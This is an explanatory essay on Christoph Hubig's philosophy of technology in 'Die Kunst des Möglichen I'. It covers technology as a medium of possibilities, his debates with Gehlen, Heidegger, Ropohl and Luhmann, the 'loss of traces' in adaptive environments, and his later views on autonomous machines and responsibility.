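# Christoph Hubig's "Die Kunst des Möglichen I": technology as a medium of action

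## What the book is and what it argues against

Christoph Hubig's *Die Kunst des Möglichen I* ("The Art of the Possible I", 2006) is the first volume of a three-volume German philosophy of technology. Hubig argues that technology is a medium as well as a stock of means. By a medium he means a structured space of possibilities that brings some means and ends within reach and puts others out of reach. People commonly think of technology only as the tools, machines and procedures that someone uses to reach an end already chosen. Before arguing for his view in detail, Hubig spends about a hundred pages on earlier philosophers, most of whom, he thinks, made the same mistake.

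Hubig, born in 1952, became professor of the philosophy of science and technology at Stuttgart in 1997, moved to a chair at Darmstadt in 2010 and retired in 2018 (TU Darmstadt 2020). He also studied mechanical engineering, and he worked for decades with the VDI, the association of German engineers, where he chaired the committee that drafted its ethical principles. The first volume (2006) covers the theory. *Die Kunst des Möglichen II* (2007) covers the ethics of technology, and *Die Kunst des Möglichen III* (2015) covers its power. Hubig develops this concept of power in debate with Michel Foucault and with actor-network theory, a school of social research that counts things as well as people as actors.

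### Technomorphic philosophy

Hubig opens the foreword by asking whether anyone needs another philosophy of technology (p. 11). He thinks so, because most existing ones are "technomorphic", meaning that philosophers modelled them, often without noticing, on technical making. In the simplest case of such making, someone has a plan, uses means and produces a work. Philosophers have described the whole world in this way, with God or nature as the maker, and have then explained human technology by its place in that world (pp. 77–78). This explanation is circular, because it relies on a view of the world already modelled on technical making.

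Hubig counts eight varieties (p. 98). They range from metaphysicians who conceive of God as a technician to the English philosopher Simon Blackburn, who would rather call himself a conceptual engineer than a philosopher. Hubig also includes evolutionary theories, because they treat evolution as a process of solving problems. He sees even biological fitness as a technical notion, since it makes offspring an instrument for the survival of the species (p. 83). That picture of fitness is dated. Most biologists define fitness by reproductive success, without reference to the good of the species, so his criticism applies more to grand evolutionary narratives than to biology.

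Hubig asks what is wrong with thinking of the world in technical terms if it works (p. 82). He answers that every technical picture of the world contains an ideal of perfection, and that people form such ideals from the particular disturbances they happen to have met. Different disturbances yield different ideals, and the adherents of each take theirs for the only one. This is why there are so many incompatible "essences" of technology, some optimistic and some pessimistic. A less obvious danger is that people start to use notions drawn from technology as rules for sorting everything else, until culture looks like organisation and progress like better organisation (p. 99).

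### Gehlen against Kapp

A dispute about human nature illustrates the circle. The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen described the human being as a *Mängelwesen*, a deficient being, poorly equipped with organs and short of the instincts that guide other animals. Technology compensates for this. Hammers and microscopes strengthen organs, the wheel relieves them, and fire and clothing replace organs that humans lack. Stable institutions provide the guidance that instinct no longer does (pp. 83–84).

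Hubig objects to several details. The view that tools are projections of organs, which Gehlen also held, does not explain how anyone could project an organ that does not exist. A sewing machine strengthens the sewing hand, but it also changes the whole process of production. Relief in one place tends to create new work in another, for the same person or somebody else (pp. 84–85).

Hubig's main objection to Gehlen is more fundamental (pp. 17–18). He asks, in translation, "Where does man get the ideal under which the lack appears as such?" Humans have no fur, but neither do earthworms, and nobody calls an earthworm deficient. Missing fur is a deficiency only for someone who wants to keep warm in a cold place and can imagine a means of doing so. That person is already thinking technically, so Gehlen has already described the human condition as a technical problem when he presents technology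 as the solution.

Ernst Kapp (1808–1896), unlike Gehlen, held that the early human was a strong and capable animal, which could not otherwise have survived long enough to invent anything. Tools then brought security, and under their protection humans lost their predatory traits. On this view, the weakness that Gehlen took for the cause of technology is one of its effects. Maye and Scholz, in *Zur Anthropologie der Medien bei Ernst Kapp*, report that Kapp's *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* ("Basic Lines of a Philosophy of Technology", 1877) still counts as the first systematic foundation of the field. Hubig disagrees. He uses the word *Grundlinien* polemically in his own subtitle and remarks that Kapp offers one basic line at most (p. 33), but he still thinks Kapp a better philosopher than Gehlen.

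Kapp's account of the tool is also subtler. People at first transfer a function of the body to an outside object without knowing it. By looking at the object, they then come to understand the organ, as when someone who has built a pump can see the heart as one. Only after that can anybody say that the tool is a projection of the organ (pp. 85–86). Kapp thus explains how people could come to describe themselves in Gehlen's terms at all, which Gehlen never asked.

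Kapp also wanted to know where the drive to project comes from. He looked for the answer in natural history, with an eye on Darwin, and put the human being at the top of a series of stages. Hubig sees this as the old circle on a larger scale, and asks what problem nature could have if evolution solves problems (p. 87). Kapp also held that an outward purpose is always conscious, which makes a purpose of nature hard to understand. Hubig prefers Hegel, who left the drive undetermined, so that we know it only by its results, as we know the mole by its hills (p. 86).

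A defender of Gehlen could answer that calling humans deficient requires no ideal, only the standard of survival, since naked humans die in a northern winter. Hubig can accept this, but it doesn't explain technology. Many species respond to cold by moving south or dying out, and only a creature that can already imagine a means can treat cold as a problem for clothing to solve. Gehlen's observation about deficiency may be sound within a theory of technology, but the theory cannot start from it.

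### Heidegger's way out

Martin Heidegger saw the circle before Hubig, who takes over much of his diagnosis. According to Heidegger, nature counts in modern technology only as stock to be ordered and secured, and human beings become part of that stock. He called this arrangement the *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". Hubig reads the term as simply a German word for "system". Heidegger's response was *Gelassenheit*, a composure that lets things be and gives up the will to master them.

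Hubig criticises both Heidegger's history of technology and his remedy, composure (pp. 99–106). Heidegger contrasted modern technology with Aristotle's concept of making, when he should have compared it with ancient technology. Ancient technology, with its irrigation, roads and cities, was already a system for making people independent of nature's accidents, as technology has been since the Neolithic. Composure might yield insight, but no one could act on it, because acting involves calculating, securing and bringing things about. Heidegger also did not explain how people are to guard possibilities they cannot know. Hubig insists that we must justify practical principles ourselves, because they cannot be justified by nature or the *Gestell* (p. 104). He concludes that we may be unable to escape technomorphic thinking altogether, but that we can still notice when we are doing it and ask what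 it hides.

### Starting from success and failure

Hubig starts from the perspective of participants, the people who design, make, sell, use, repair and scrap technical things. Nobody can experiment on technology as a whole by taking it away from humanity and watching what happens, but participants experiment all the time and find that things go well or badly (pp. 30–31). For Hubig, the possibility of failure is what distinguishes action from mere behaviour (p. 18). When a result falls short of the plan or has unplanned properties, the people involved can infer something about conditions they could not have inspected directly.

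Hubig calls his method dialectical and admits that the word is risky (p. 31). Once people have realised one option, they easily take it for the only one there was. In a town with streets built for cars, for example, driving soon seems to be simply how people get about. The dialectician looks for irritations, such as disappointed expectations or equally good results reached by another route, and uses them to show that the same conditions would have allowed something else. The "contradiction" lies between the realised option and the possibilities that its realisation excluded (p. 32). Hubig wants to bring those possibilities back to mind so that people can take them up again. He does not expect the method to produce the one true definition of technology.

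Hubig treats "technology" itself as a concept of reflection, a term he takes from Kant (pp. 232–234). Such concepts, like "inner" and "outer", name a point of view from which we compare things, rather than a class of things. When we speak of technology, on this account, we consider how far procedures, abilities, actions and results are at our disposal. "Nature" and "culture" stand for what is not at our disposal in a given act. We call it nature if we regard it as simply there, and culture if we regard it as handed down (pp. 234, 240).

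Hubig points out that the line between the natural and the technical depends on how we describe things. He finds it sensible enough for everyday use to call a crystal in a cave natural and one grown in a laboratory technical. But when we consider a larger system, we find human influence in places that looked untouched. According to scientists, no basic cycle on earth, including the nitrogen cycle, is now free of it (pp. 235–236).

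On this view, the technical extends well beyond hardware. Hubig distinguishes material, intellectual and social techniques, and finds all three in Greek myth (pp. 37–39). Hephaestus forges tools and weapons, and Athena teaches pottery and weaving. Athena also turns a cry of pain into melody and verse, which is an intellectual technique for handling signs. In the *Oresteia* she introduces a social technique when she replaces blood vengeance with a court of law. Intellectual and social techniques also have a material basis, since every sign has a material carrier (p. 12).

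### The art of the possible

The *Kunst* of the title is as broad as the Greek *techné*, covering skills, procedures, the knowledge of procedures, their execution, the means and the products (pp. 27–28). Hubig intends "of the possible" in two senses (pp. 28–29). People exercise their art within possibilities they find already there, such as the laws of nature, and get some results they did not expect along with those they wanted. They also exercise it on possibilities, by creating new ones that they or others may later realise. For example, the builders of an irrigation canal depend on water running downhill, and the finished canal lets farmers plan for a harvest in a dry year and consider crops that would have been foolish to plant before.

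People look for means to ends they already have, but they also discover new ends through the means they have. Hubig complains that earlier writers either took one side or presented both without connecting them. A philosopher who begins with a fixed list of human needs will miss the discovery of new ends. Hubig gives special weight to the making of possibilities because, since technology first took shape, its users have wanted to be able to count on succeeding again, not just to succeed once (p. 13), and this is already an attempt to shape the space of possibilities itself.

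### Two objections

Hubig addresses the suspicion that a concept this wide turns everything into technology and all philosophy into philosophy of technology, while losing sight of the machines and other artefacts that the subject used to be about (pp. 23–25). He replies that artefacts remain his focus and that studying them requires the wider concept. Nobody can deal rationally with a technical system without concepts and agreements between people, which are intellectual and social techniques. These depend in turn on material technique, and Hubig thinks this dependence also limits the inquiry.

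A link to material technique is hardly enough by itself, because if every sign needs a material carrier, the link excludes nothing that anyone has ever said or written. The concept of reflection is a better answer. We can ask what any object weighs without believing that everything is weight, and we can likewise ask how far anything is at our disposal without believing that everything is technology. Hubig himself warns that a concept stretched until everything looks technomorphic would be as arbitrary as the doctrine that all is nature, or that all culture is text (p. 232). So the reply succeeds, but the part it depends on comes two hundred pages later.

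The other objection is that technology leaves out the living body, emotions, drives and the things that simply happen to us (pp. 25–27). Hubig answers that we already use technical concepts whenever we try to point to something purely non-technical. For example, we think of organs as tools with functions. A small child, pulled between attraction and aversion, has to learn what pain and joy are and how they differ from discomfort or excitement, and children learn this differently in different cultures.

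This is plausible as a claim about description, but it does not follow that pain begins with the learning, and the child who is tossed about beforehand suggests that it doesn't. Hubig also claims that civilisation has shaped the existence of our vegetative functions from the embryo onwards, as well as our knowledge of them (p. 26). But diet and medicine affect a heartbeat without making it an artefact. So strong a claim also undermines his method, which depends on resistance, where someone expects one thing and another happens. If everything were a product of technique, it is hard to see what could resist. He says elsewhere that reflection must open itself to something other than its own concepts (p. 75). That fits the modest thesis that nobody describes the body from a standpoint outside all technique, and it gives him good reason to drop the stronger one.

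## Technology as a system of possibilities, and how other philosophers responded

Hubig calls technology both a system and a structured space of possibilities, but he doesn't explain "possibility" or "system" until page 165. These explanations matter because if "possible" covered everything people can imagine, it would make no difference which technology they had, and if systems ran by themselves, the people in them would have nothing to shape.

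### Four senses of "possible"

Hubig borrows four senses of the word from the German philosopher Oskar Becker (pp. 165–169). In the table, *p* stands for a statement such as "there is a bridge here", M for "it is possible that", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and".

| Sense of "possible" | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free of contradiction | M*p* | A bridge to the moon, which nobody can build but anyone can imagine |
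| Contingent | M*p* ∧ M¬*p* | A bridge over the local river, which the world as it is allows but does not require |
| Changeable | *p* ∧ M¬*p* | A standing bridge that the town could pull down or convert |
| Able to come into being | ¬*p* ∧ M*p* | A bridge that nobody has built yet, where the banks are firm and the timber is ready |

Freedom from contradiction is the weakest sense of possibility, since it also covers things that could not be otherwise, which contingency excludes. The last two rows of the table divide the contingent into what exists but could be different and what does not exist but could come about. Hubig warns against confusing contingency with chance, because chance follows no rule, while people can find rules for what is contingent and so form expectations about it.

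He suspects that writers on media disagree partly because they have different kinds of possibility in mind (p. 165). Those who call a power grid a medium are thinking of changes to something that exists, such as moving energy from one place to another. Those who compare a medium to clay are thinking of new things that could take shape in it. A machine can count as either a medium or a finished form. Even once built, it produces nothing until someone supplies material, energy or a signal, so in relation to its products it is still an open possibility (p. 167).

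Hubig admits that nobody can define possibility without already using the notion. The ancient writer Diogenes Laertius defined the possible as whatever is capable of being true, but "capable" already means "possible" (p. 169). Explaining media by possibility therefore replaces one basic notion with another. This is less of a problem than it seems, because people can distinguish kinds of possibility and work with them without a definition, as geometers do with points.

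Nobody can survey a whole space of possibilities, either. Following Kant, Hubig holds that only experience can prove a thing really possible, and he explains how using the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of exemplification (pp. 170–171). A concept A denotes everything of which it is true, or D(A) = {x | A(x) is true}. Exemplification runs the other way, from one actual thing x in this set back to A. In this sense, a tailor's swatch is a sample of a cloth, and a bridge that has carried a lorry is a sample of what such bridges can bear. People learn what a technology makes possible from samples like these.

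### Two theories of systems

Hubig draws his concept of "system" from two theories that he wants to combine (pp. 171–183). Günter Ropohl, an engineer and philosopher, starts from people who act, while the sociologist Niklas Luhmann starts from what happens between them.

Hubig considers Ropohl's *Allgemeine Technologie* ("General Technology", 1979) the most comprehensive general theory of technology, and presents his own book as a complement to it (p. 13). For Ropohl, a device is a potential function. A washing machine in a shop can wash clothes, but its function becomes real only when people see that it does one of their chores and make it part of their housework. Organisations and institutions use technology in the same way on a larger scale. Where technology seems to dominate people, Ropohl looks for a conflict between their aims and other people's, and he hopes that "technological enlightenment"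 can resolve it (p. 172).

Luhmann begins with a problem that the American sociologist Talcott Parsons called double contingency. When two people deal with each other, both have choices, and neither can be sure what the other will choose. Societies have developed media that make such dealings more likely to succeed, and systems that sort things in their own terms. In science, statements are true or false, and in the economy, people can pay or they can't (pp. 172–173). Luhmann thinks technology makes procedures in all these systems more dependable, through what he calls tight coupling, and he does not regard it as a further system.

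The elements of a medium are loosely coupled, meaning they can combine in many ways, as sounds can form many words. Technology couples causes to effects so tightly that users can ignore nearly everything else. Luhmann therefore calls it a simplification that works (p. 176). A driver, for example, can brake without knowing any hydraulics. Hubig restates the idea in terms of functions (p. 180). In a tightly coupled system, an equation such as y = 3x holds strictly, and only the value of x is open. In a loosely coupled one, the constant 3 and the way the equation connects its terms could also be different.

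Hubig agrees with Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, that loosely coupled systems are usually safer. A factory with a full warehouse, for example, can keep running when a delivery is late. But flexibility often requires elaborate arrangements, and when something unforeseen disrupts them, the whole system may collapse instead of one part (p. 179). Software that reroutes power around every fault in a grid would be one such arrangement.

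Hubig argues against Ropohl that actors do not create all the conditions of their actions (p. 179). Some conditions emerge over time from what many people do, without anyone intending the result. For example, every firm in an industry acts on purpose, but nobody designed the division of labour they all rely on. People can reshape such conditions only within limits, because reshaping them depends on other conditions they do not control. Hubig expects more from measures by organisations and institutions, but even then nobody can know in advance whether the result will be stable.

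Hubig bases his criticism of Luhmann on Luhmann's own claim that the difference between medium and form depends on the observer (pp. 176–177). Words, for example, are forms in relation to sounds and a medium for sentences. Luhmann nevertheless counts technology only as form, though by his reasoning it must also be a medium for whatever people do with it.

Hubig also criticizes Luhmann for leaving out the actors. As Hubig reads him, Luhmann holds that only systems can observe themselves, each in its own terms. But people belong to several systems at once. A company doctor, for instance, has to weigh medical reasons against costs, and the decision changes what happens in both systems. Luhmann observed the economy and the law as a scientist, using terms he had invented for the purpose. Hubig concludes that the only closed system here is Luhmann's theory (p. 177).

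The joke is better than the argument, because Luhmann could answer that sociologists do observe the economy in scientific terms when they ask which statements about it are true. The company doctor is a harder case for him, because somebody has to weigh the competing considerations.

Hubig thus keeps Ropohl's actors and adds Luhmann's conditions that no actor made. He then says that the space of possibilities has no fixed structure of its own, only one that depends on how people conceive of their actions (p. 180). This is only partly right. What someone wants to do determines whether a river is an obstacle or a route, but not how much weight a bridge can bear. Hubig needs facts of this second kind, since on his own account people learn about a medium when their plans fail.

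### Does technology have a momentum of its own?

Hubig rejects the common claim that technology develops by its own momentum (*Eigendynamik*) and compares it to a mistake in biology (pp. 182–183). Vitalists such as Hans Driesch saw no physical explanation for how pieces of a cut-up organism could grow into complete organisms, so they assumed a special life force. Later scientists no longer needed this force because they explained organisms as open systems that draw on their surroundings. Hubig thinks that anyone who defines social systems without actors will have to invent a similar force to take the actors' place. He sees no reason to believe in "such a ghost", and he rejects the idea of an autonomous technology again in volume III.

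Ten pages earlier, Hubig had defended Luhmann against a similar charge from Ropohl, that Luhmann turns the system into a mysterious living being (p. 173). Hubig should have explained that the two passages are compatible if Luhmann's theory needs something like a person, even though Luhmann does not describe systems as persons.

Hubig's argument does not apply to a more modest notion of momentum, which is only that past investments, habits and standards make a technology hard to redirect. This notion assumes no hidden agent, and Hubig's own view that there are conditions nobody made supports it. He quotes with approval Luhmann's remark that society must rely on its technology because other options are no longer available (p. 178), a situation that can feel very much like momentum to the people affected.

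### Thermostats, roads and springs

Engineers distinguish steering (producing an output from an input) from regulation (securing that process against disturbance). Hubig uses the distinction to show that technology can be a medium in more than one way (pp. 181–182).

A boiler at a given setting keeps a room warm until the weather changes. A thermostat makes the result dependable again by comparing the actual temperature with the desired one and adjusting the boiler. In Hubig's terms, regulation turns the loose coupling between the heating and its surroundings into a tight one. He defines tight coupling by one-to-one relations (p. 180), which is stricter than necessary, because a good heating system produces the same room temperature in many kinds of weather. Each input only needs to lead to one dependable output.

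Regulation can also work in advance, when a controller uses a model of how a disturbance will act to respond before the harm is done. Hubig's thermostat is an example of this, because it adjusts the boiler according to the temperature outside, whereas an ordinary room thermostat responds to the temperature in the room. His misclassification doesn't affect the point, since both devices secure the success of steering. People who use hand tools do something similar when they arrange their surroundings, for example when a carpenter clamps a board before sawing it.

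Hubig argues that a thermostat ensures that steering succeeds, while roads and suspension make steering possible at all. Drivers would have few places to steer to without a road network, and if a car had no suspension, it would take every bump directly and nobody could hold a course on rough ground.

He connects this with two uses of the word "possible". We can ascribe a possibility to a thing, as when we say a boiler can keep a room at 20 degrees. We can also say "it is possible that" about a whole situation, such as one in which someone can drive from here to the coast. An electronic system that stops a car from skidding belongs to the first group, like a thermostat. A suspension that adapts to the road belongs to both, because it regulates itself and so allows the driver to steer.

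The boundary between enabling and improving is not sharp. A car without springs steers well enough on smooth asphalt, so whether suspension enables steering or only improves it depends on the ground. Hubig can accept this because he says the same about the boundary between medium and form.

The road network raises a bigger difficulty for Hubig. People notice a broken thermostat because the room gets cold, but a missing road produces no failed journey, because nobody sets out. People therefore learn much more from failure about regulation than about the conditions that make steering possible at all. To learn about those conditions, they have to compare, for instance by visiting a town with a tramway. Hubig's method allows for comparison, since he counts equally good results achieved in another way among the things that should make us think. But he relies mainly on failure, which is poorly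 suited to learning about roads.

### A small reception, mostly among colleagues

Few people outside Hubig's own circle seem to have written about the book. Reviews of the first volume and discussions of it in English are hard to find. Even Ropohl, the sharpest critic, belonged to this circle. He and Armin Grunwald were both in the group of philosophers, with roots in the VDI, whom Hubig thanks in the preface for two decades of discussion (p. 13).

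Much of the later work appeared in publications where Hubig had a role. Albrecht Fritzsche's *Schatten des Unbestimmten* ("Shadows of the Indeterminate", 2009) has separate sections on spaces of possibility and on mediality, Hubig's term for the way a medium both enables and limits what people can do. Fritzsche was then doing research at Hubig's institute in Stuttgart, and Hubig was on the advisory board of the series that included the book. Hubig also co-edits a yearbook for the philosophy of technology, whose volume *Steuern und Regeln* (2019) is about steering and regulation.

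A Festschrift for Hubig, *Möglichkeiten der Reflexion* ("Possibilities of Reflection"), followed in 2018. One of its editors, Michael Nerurkar, had helped proofread volume I. In his contribution, Grunwald treats technology as the transformation of spaces of possibility. Nicole Karafyllis, who once worked for Ropohl, wrote about his dispute with Hubig.

That dispute is the most substantial part of the reception. Ropohl (2010), in *Technikbegriffe zwischen Äquivokation und Reflexion* ("Concepts of Technology between Equivocation and Reflection"), distinguishes philosophers who stipulate what the word "technology" should cover from those who try to interpret technology's essence. He prefers to stipulate, because he thinks definitions are never true or false, only more or less useful. His own definition covers artefacts and the actions in which people make and use them. He lists Hubig's concept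 of reflection among the recent interpretations of technology's essence, and warns that debating concepts cannot replace analysing problems.

The classification is unfair, since Hubig uses the concept of reflection to avoid saying what technology essentially is. The warning is harder to dismiss, because his examples of the thermostat, the road and the suspension together take up about two pages. Showing what someone using his concepts could find that an engineer would miss would require a much longer study of one technology.

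Ropohl and Hubig later argued in print, in *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie 2015* (2014). Jonas Blöhbaum reports the exchange in *Vom Sachsystem der Mittel zum Medium der Arbeit* ("From Framework of Means to Medium of Work", 2021), a master's thesis from Darmstadt with Hubig as its first examiner. According to Blöhbaum, Ropohl accused Hubig of "virtualising" technology and losing sight of the things themselves. Ropohl also considered possibility secondary, because we know that something is really possible only once it has become actual.

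Blöhbaum replies that drivers rely on the brakes being able to stop the car, and do not merely hope that this will turn out to have been true. When the car skids, they blame the tyres or the wet road and do not conclude that braking is impossible. A spiral spring is a simpler example. It has one length at any moment but would have a different length under a different weight, which is why people can build scales with it.

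This is a good answer, and Hubig had already accepted Ropohl's premise when he agreed with Kant that only experience can prove a real possibility. Possibilities still matter, because people use past successes as samples when they plan their next action. Blöhbaum also observes that Ropohl had little reason to object to the idea, since his *Allgemeine Technologie* is full of possible uses and possibilities for action. Blöhbaum agrees with Hubig that the two approaches complement each other, but thinks a gap remains because Ropohl describes devices without reference to means and ends. He thinks philosophers still need Ropohl's kind of theory, because they cannot trace a success or failure to its cause without a precise account of the machine.

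Blöhbaum tests Hubig's ideas on the machinery Karl Marx described in *Capital*. Marx does not call machinery a medium, but Blöhbaum thinks the term fits. A spinning machine is a means of making yarn, but together with the rest of the factory it also determines what kind of work spinning is and which ends a spinner can pursue. A worker can swap one tool for another but cannot do this with a factory. The example also counts against the charge of virtualising technology, since a nineteenth-century cotton mill is a physical object.

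Blöhbaum sometimes disagrees with Hubig's defenders. Philipp Richter, another editor of the Festschrift, has argued that inventors create new schemes of action rather than new things. Blöhbaum objects that this view really would virtualise technology, because an idea without a working prototype is not yet an invention.

The thesis applies Hubig's concepts more than it independently tests them, but its choice of Marx brings out how people with power can present a choice as a limit of the technology, a point that volume I leaves in the background. Blöhbaum recounts Marx's observation that factory owners spoke of technical limits whenever someone asked for better working conditions, although their whole industry had grown by overcoming such limits. Workers who know the machinery only from their own place in it may be unable to tell such a choice from a real limit.

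## Adaptive environments and AI: when a technology's limits become hard to notice

The workers in Marx's cotton mill ran into limits every day, though they may not have known whether the machinery or the owner's decisions imposed them. At the end of his chapter on technology as a medium, Hubig turns to systems that adjust to their users so smoothly that the users rarely run into limits (pp. 183–191). He calls the consequence the "loss of traces". A trace is a mark that a medium leaves on a result, from which people can infer, fallibly, what conditions produced the result.

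Hubig takes the diagnosis from the media theorists Paul Virilio and Friedrich Kittler (p. 161). The phrase had already appeared in the title of a chapter he published a year before the book, *»Wirkliche Virtualität«. Medialitätsveränderung der Technik und der Verlust der Spuren* (2005). He was thinking mainly of ubiquitous computing, which puts small networked computers into cars, rooms and clothes so that these surroundings register what people do and respond to it.

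### How competence depends on resistance

Hubig starts from how people become competent (pp. 184–185). They plan a result, get a somewhat different one and work out why. Someone baking in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, takes out a loaf that is burnt on one side, concludes that the oven is hotter at the back and turns the next loaf halfway through. With practice, people become more skilful under existing conditions and also learn to choose between conditions or change them. Hubig thinks people form part of their identity this way, because they answer the question "Who am I?" by finding out what they can do. He adds that this covers only the technical side of identity and leaves questions of meaning aside.

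Now suppose the oven has a camera, recognises the loaf and corrects the heat by itself. The bread is better, but the baker learns nothing about ovens. Hubig sees the same pattern on a larger scale in what he calls the utopia of information technology, in which surroundings adapt to people's current needs (p. 161). He borrows a phrase from Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, for whom the world would then be only "our unfolded brain". People would no longer meet the obstacles that make them aware of their own abilities.

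Adaptive surroundings also have purposes built into them (p. 164). An ordinary oven is a medium for many dishes and leaves the choice to the cook, whereas the designers of the adaptive one had to decide what good bread is. Hubig's word for this is *informiert*, which means "informed" or, literally, "given a form". Some purposes come from third parties who steer the system for their own ends, and others develop as the system adapts. Users neither set these purposes nor asked anyone else to, so they have little chance to accept, reject or modify them.

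Designers have to simplify. They model the features of a situation that they consider relevant and the kind of user they expect, and the system then follows the motto "do the obvious" (p. 189). What counts as obvious depends on the stereotype of the user. Hubig points out that the classic definition of a stereotype is circular, because it refers to the information typical of the users to whom the stereotype applies.

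The interface between people and technology also becomes harder to examine. Hubig compares spectacles with a retinal implant (p. 186). People can take spectacles off and notice where they distort. Blind people who had regained some sight through an implant said it was like watching television, because they received images but could not control the focus. Hubig describes the implant as sending signals straight to the visual centre of the brain. It actually stimulates the retina, but the comparison does not depend on this detail.

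According to Hubig, interfaces become opaque to the people who deal with them, or nobody can reshape them any more, but they do not objectively disappear. A few pages later he writes that they have disappeared (pp. 189–190), although the earlier wording fits his argument better.

The loss matters most when something goes wrong (p. 190). Suppose a navigation system sends a driver down a narrow side street and the journey takes longer than usual. The driver may have entered the wrong address, the operator may be spreading traffic over several routes, other drivers may have filled the street by following the same advice, or there may be roadworks missing from the system's data. According to Hubig, users of adaptive systems can no longer tell such causes apart, so they learn nothing from the failure. This claim is too sweeping. Drivers who know the town can ignore the advice for a week and compare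 their journey times, though they can no longer learn quickly from a single failure.

In simulations, too, people can't easily trace what they encounter back to what produced it (p. 187). An economic forecast presents a possible state of affairs, and people wonder whether it will become actual while experts with rival models disagree. When people deal with a robot or a figure in a virtual world, they feel an actual effect but wonder whether anything real lies behind it.

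Hubig takes this furthest with a virtual fitting room (p. 188), where customers see themselves in a new coat, in settings the system has chosen using data about them. He concludes that their pleasure or disappointment already serves a function in the system and is therefore not really their own experience. But a customer's pleasure in the coat is still her own, even if the system makes use of it. A better objection is that she has learned little about the coat, since she has seen it only in settings where it looks good.

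### Classical and "transclassical" technology

In Hubig's account, classical technology strengthens, relieves or replaces what people do by natural means (p. 184). People set it in motion for their own ends, can see where their part stops and the machine's begins, and learn from the difference between plan and result. They are less able to do this with "transclassical" technology, such as smart environments and what Nicole Karafyllis calls biofacts, which are living things whose growth or reproduction people have caused technically, such as genetically modified plants (pp. 186–187). People can arrange the conditions under which a biofact works, but not the process itself, and once technical and natural causes have fused in its growth, nobody can tell them apart by looking at the result.

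Hubig argues that only the interfaces between people and technical systems have changed, not the nature of technology (pp. 183–184). He is responding to predictions of a "posthuman" age in which technology reproduces itself and pushes human beings aside, which seemed to confirm Luhmann's picture of systems that carry on without actors. Hubig had just rejected the related idea that technology has a momentum of its own. He also objects to the fashionable word "hybridisation", because engineers know exactly where the petrol engine and the electric motor meet in a hybrid car, while the boundary between people and technical systems is becoming unclear.

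Human beings have always been hybrids (pp. 185–186). In the riddle about the creature that goes on four legs, then two, then three, the third leg is an old man's stick. Breeders made biofacts long before genetic engineering. A trodden path through wild country is already an informed environment, because earlier walkers have solved a problem for later ones.

The path is a good test of the contrast, because walkers often can't see why it bends. It may avoid a bog, or a farmer who once kept a fierce dog. But a walker can step off it and find out. Hubig makes a similar point when he says that the old habits and routines remained reversible, at least in principle (p. 186). If so, a smart system doesn't have to be transparent to leave traces. It may be enough that users can switch the adaptation off and compare how the system behaves without it.

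### What people gain

Hubig concedes that people have long regarded leaving no trace as a mark of good technology (p. 184). Technology brings relief partly because nobody has to think about it. Mark Weiser, the American computer scientist who proposed ubiquitous computing in the early 1990s, wrote in 1994 that "a good tool is an invisible tool", a line which opens the chapter *Weisers Ubicomp*. He hoped that computers in the background would leave people more time for each other.

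Hubig also does not object when people knowingly hand a purpose over to a system (p. 164). Someone who sets the heating to 19 degrees has delegated a task and can tell that something has gone wrong if the house is cold. The problem arises when purposes emerge from processes that the people involved cannot control.

Hubig also says that people can become more competent by trying things out without risk, observing themselves from outside and getting help in diagnosing a situation (pp. 188–189). A flight simulator, for instance, is entirely artificial, yet instructors use it to confront trainee pilots with engine failures. Resistance therefore disappears when designers remove it, not simply because an environment is virtual.

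How much competence people lose is an empirical question, and Hubig offers no evidence on it. In the book he says only that losses can occur (p. 189). His December 2007 article *Ubiquitous Computing* (Hubig, 2007) calls them inevitable, for developers as well as users. The book's more cautious claim is easier to defend, because people may gain one skill as they lose another. For example, drivers who no longer read maps may have become good at judging when to distrust the navigation system.

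### The rule to preserve traces

Hubig therefore concludes that the central directive of media ethics should be to preserve traces, or to produce them deliberately, so that people can critically view results that reach them through a medium (p. 171). His model is Sherlock Holmes, who in Hubig's view did better than Scotland Yard because he constantly mistrusted his own inferences.

Hubig proposes to restore traces indirectly, through communication alongside ordinary use, because people usually do not want to see the workings of the systems they use (pp. 190–191). Before a system goes into service, developers and users would compare their ideas of what a typical user wants. Later, when something puzzled them, users could ask about the system's strategies and limits, and the system would remind them of points at which they could opt out. People would discuss in public forums whether a practice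 had proved itself. Hubig recommends long-term monitoring of biofacts and research into indicators of their effects, with a moratorium where nobody knows what to look for.

In the 2007 article, Hubig makes the directive the "first commandment of media ethics" and bases it on autonomy. He argues that people constantly submit to institutions and technical systems, and that they remain free as long as they can see what they are submitting to and can stop. Smart systems put this freedom at risk because they relieve people even of deciding to delegate. Like the *Heinzelmännchen*, the helpful gnomes of German legend, they do the work unasked.

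Hubig now also wants systems to explain their own actions and the conditions under which they act. He imagines a driver-assistance system that detects the driver's falling alertness and offers a dialogue about how driver and system have been working together. He also notes that users who hide their data traces or refuse a service leave further traces that third parties can interpret. As a result, operators can learn more and more about users, who learn less and less about the system.

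These proposals grew out of joint work in Stuttgart. Wiegerling (2007), in *Das Grundproblem des UbiComp und das Stuttgarter Konzept der Parallelkommunikation*, presents the "Stuttgart concept of parallel communication" as an attempt to address the disappearance of the interface and the loss of resistance. He considers experiences of resistance central to personal identity.

### Autonomous machines and responsibility

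Hubig's 2019 paper *Haben autonome Maschinen Verantwortung?* ("Do Autonomous Machines Have Responsibility?") uses self-driving cars, robots and machine learning as examples. It distinguishes three types of autonomy, which he had set out at length in volume III. A system with operative autonomy chooses the means to a given end, as a driver-assistance system does when it adapts the speed to the weather. A system with strategic autonomy also chooses and ranks ends under a general goal, as software does when it runs a whole factory and postpones one job to finish another. Moral autonomy means recognising principles as valid and answering for them, and people can neither delegate nor simulate it.

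Machines cannot bear responsibility in the strong sense, which requires, among other things, the ability to justify one's actions by norms. Hubig allows them a weak responsibility for the scope for action that people delegate to them, but people remain responsible for delegating it. Where a machine merely behaves as a moral agent would, its responsibility is simulated, although it may be convenient in law to treat it as real.

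Hubig sees no objection to ascribing an elementary form of consciousness to intelligent systems, since they turn sensor data into representations and can even form a model of themselves. But he denies them self-consciousness, by which he means a decision to recognise oneself as responsible for the rules and goals one accepts. A system might report that it lacks some piece of information, but it could not say that it had declined an opportunity to learn something because it did not recognise the principles behind it.

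Any chatbot can now produce that sentence. Hubig could answer that a chatbot does so without any act of recognition. He may be right, but we can no longer tell the difference from what machines can say. He argues that no self-model can be complete, because a representation of oneself always leaves out the act of representing. But this is just as true of people, and he does not explain why nobody could ever build recognition into a machine.

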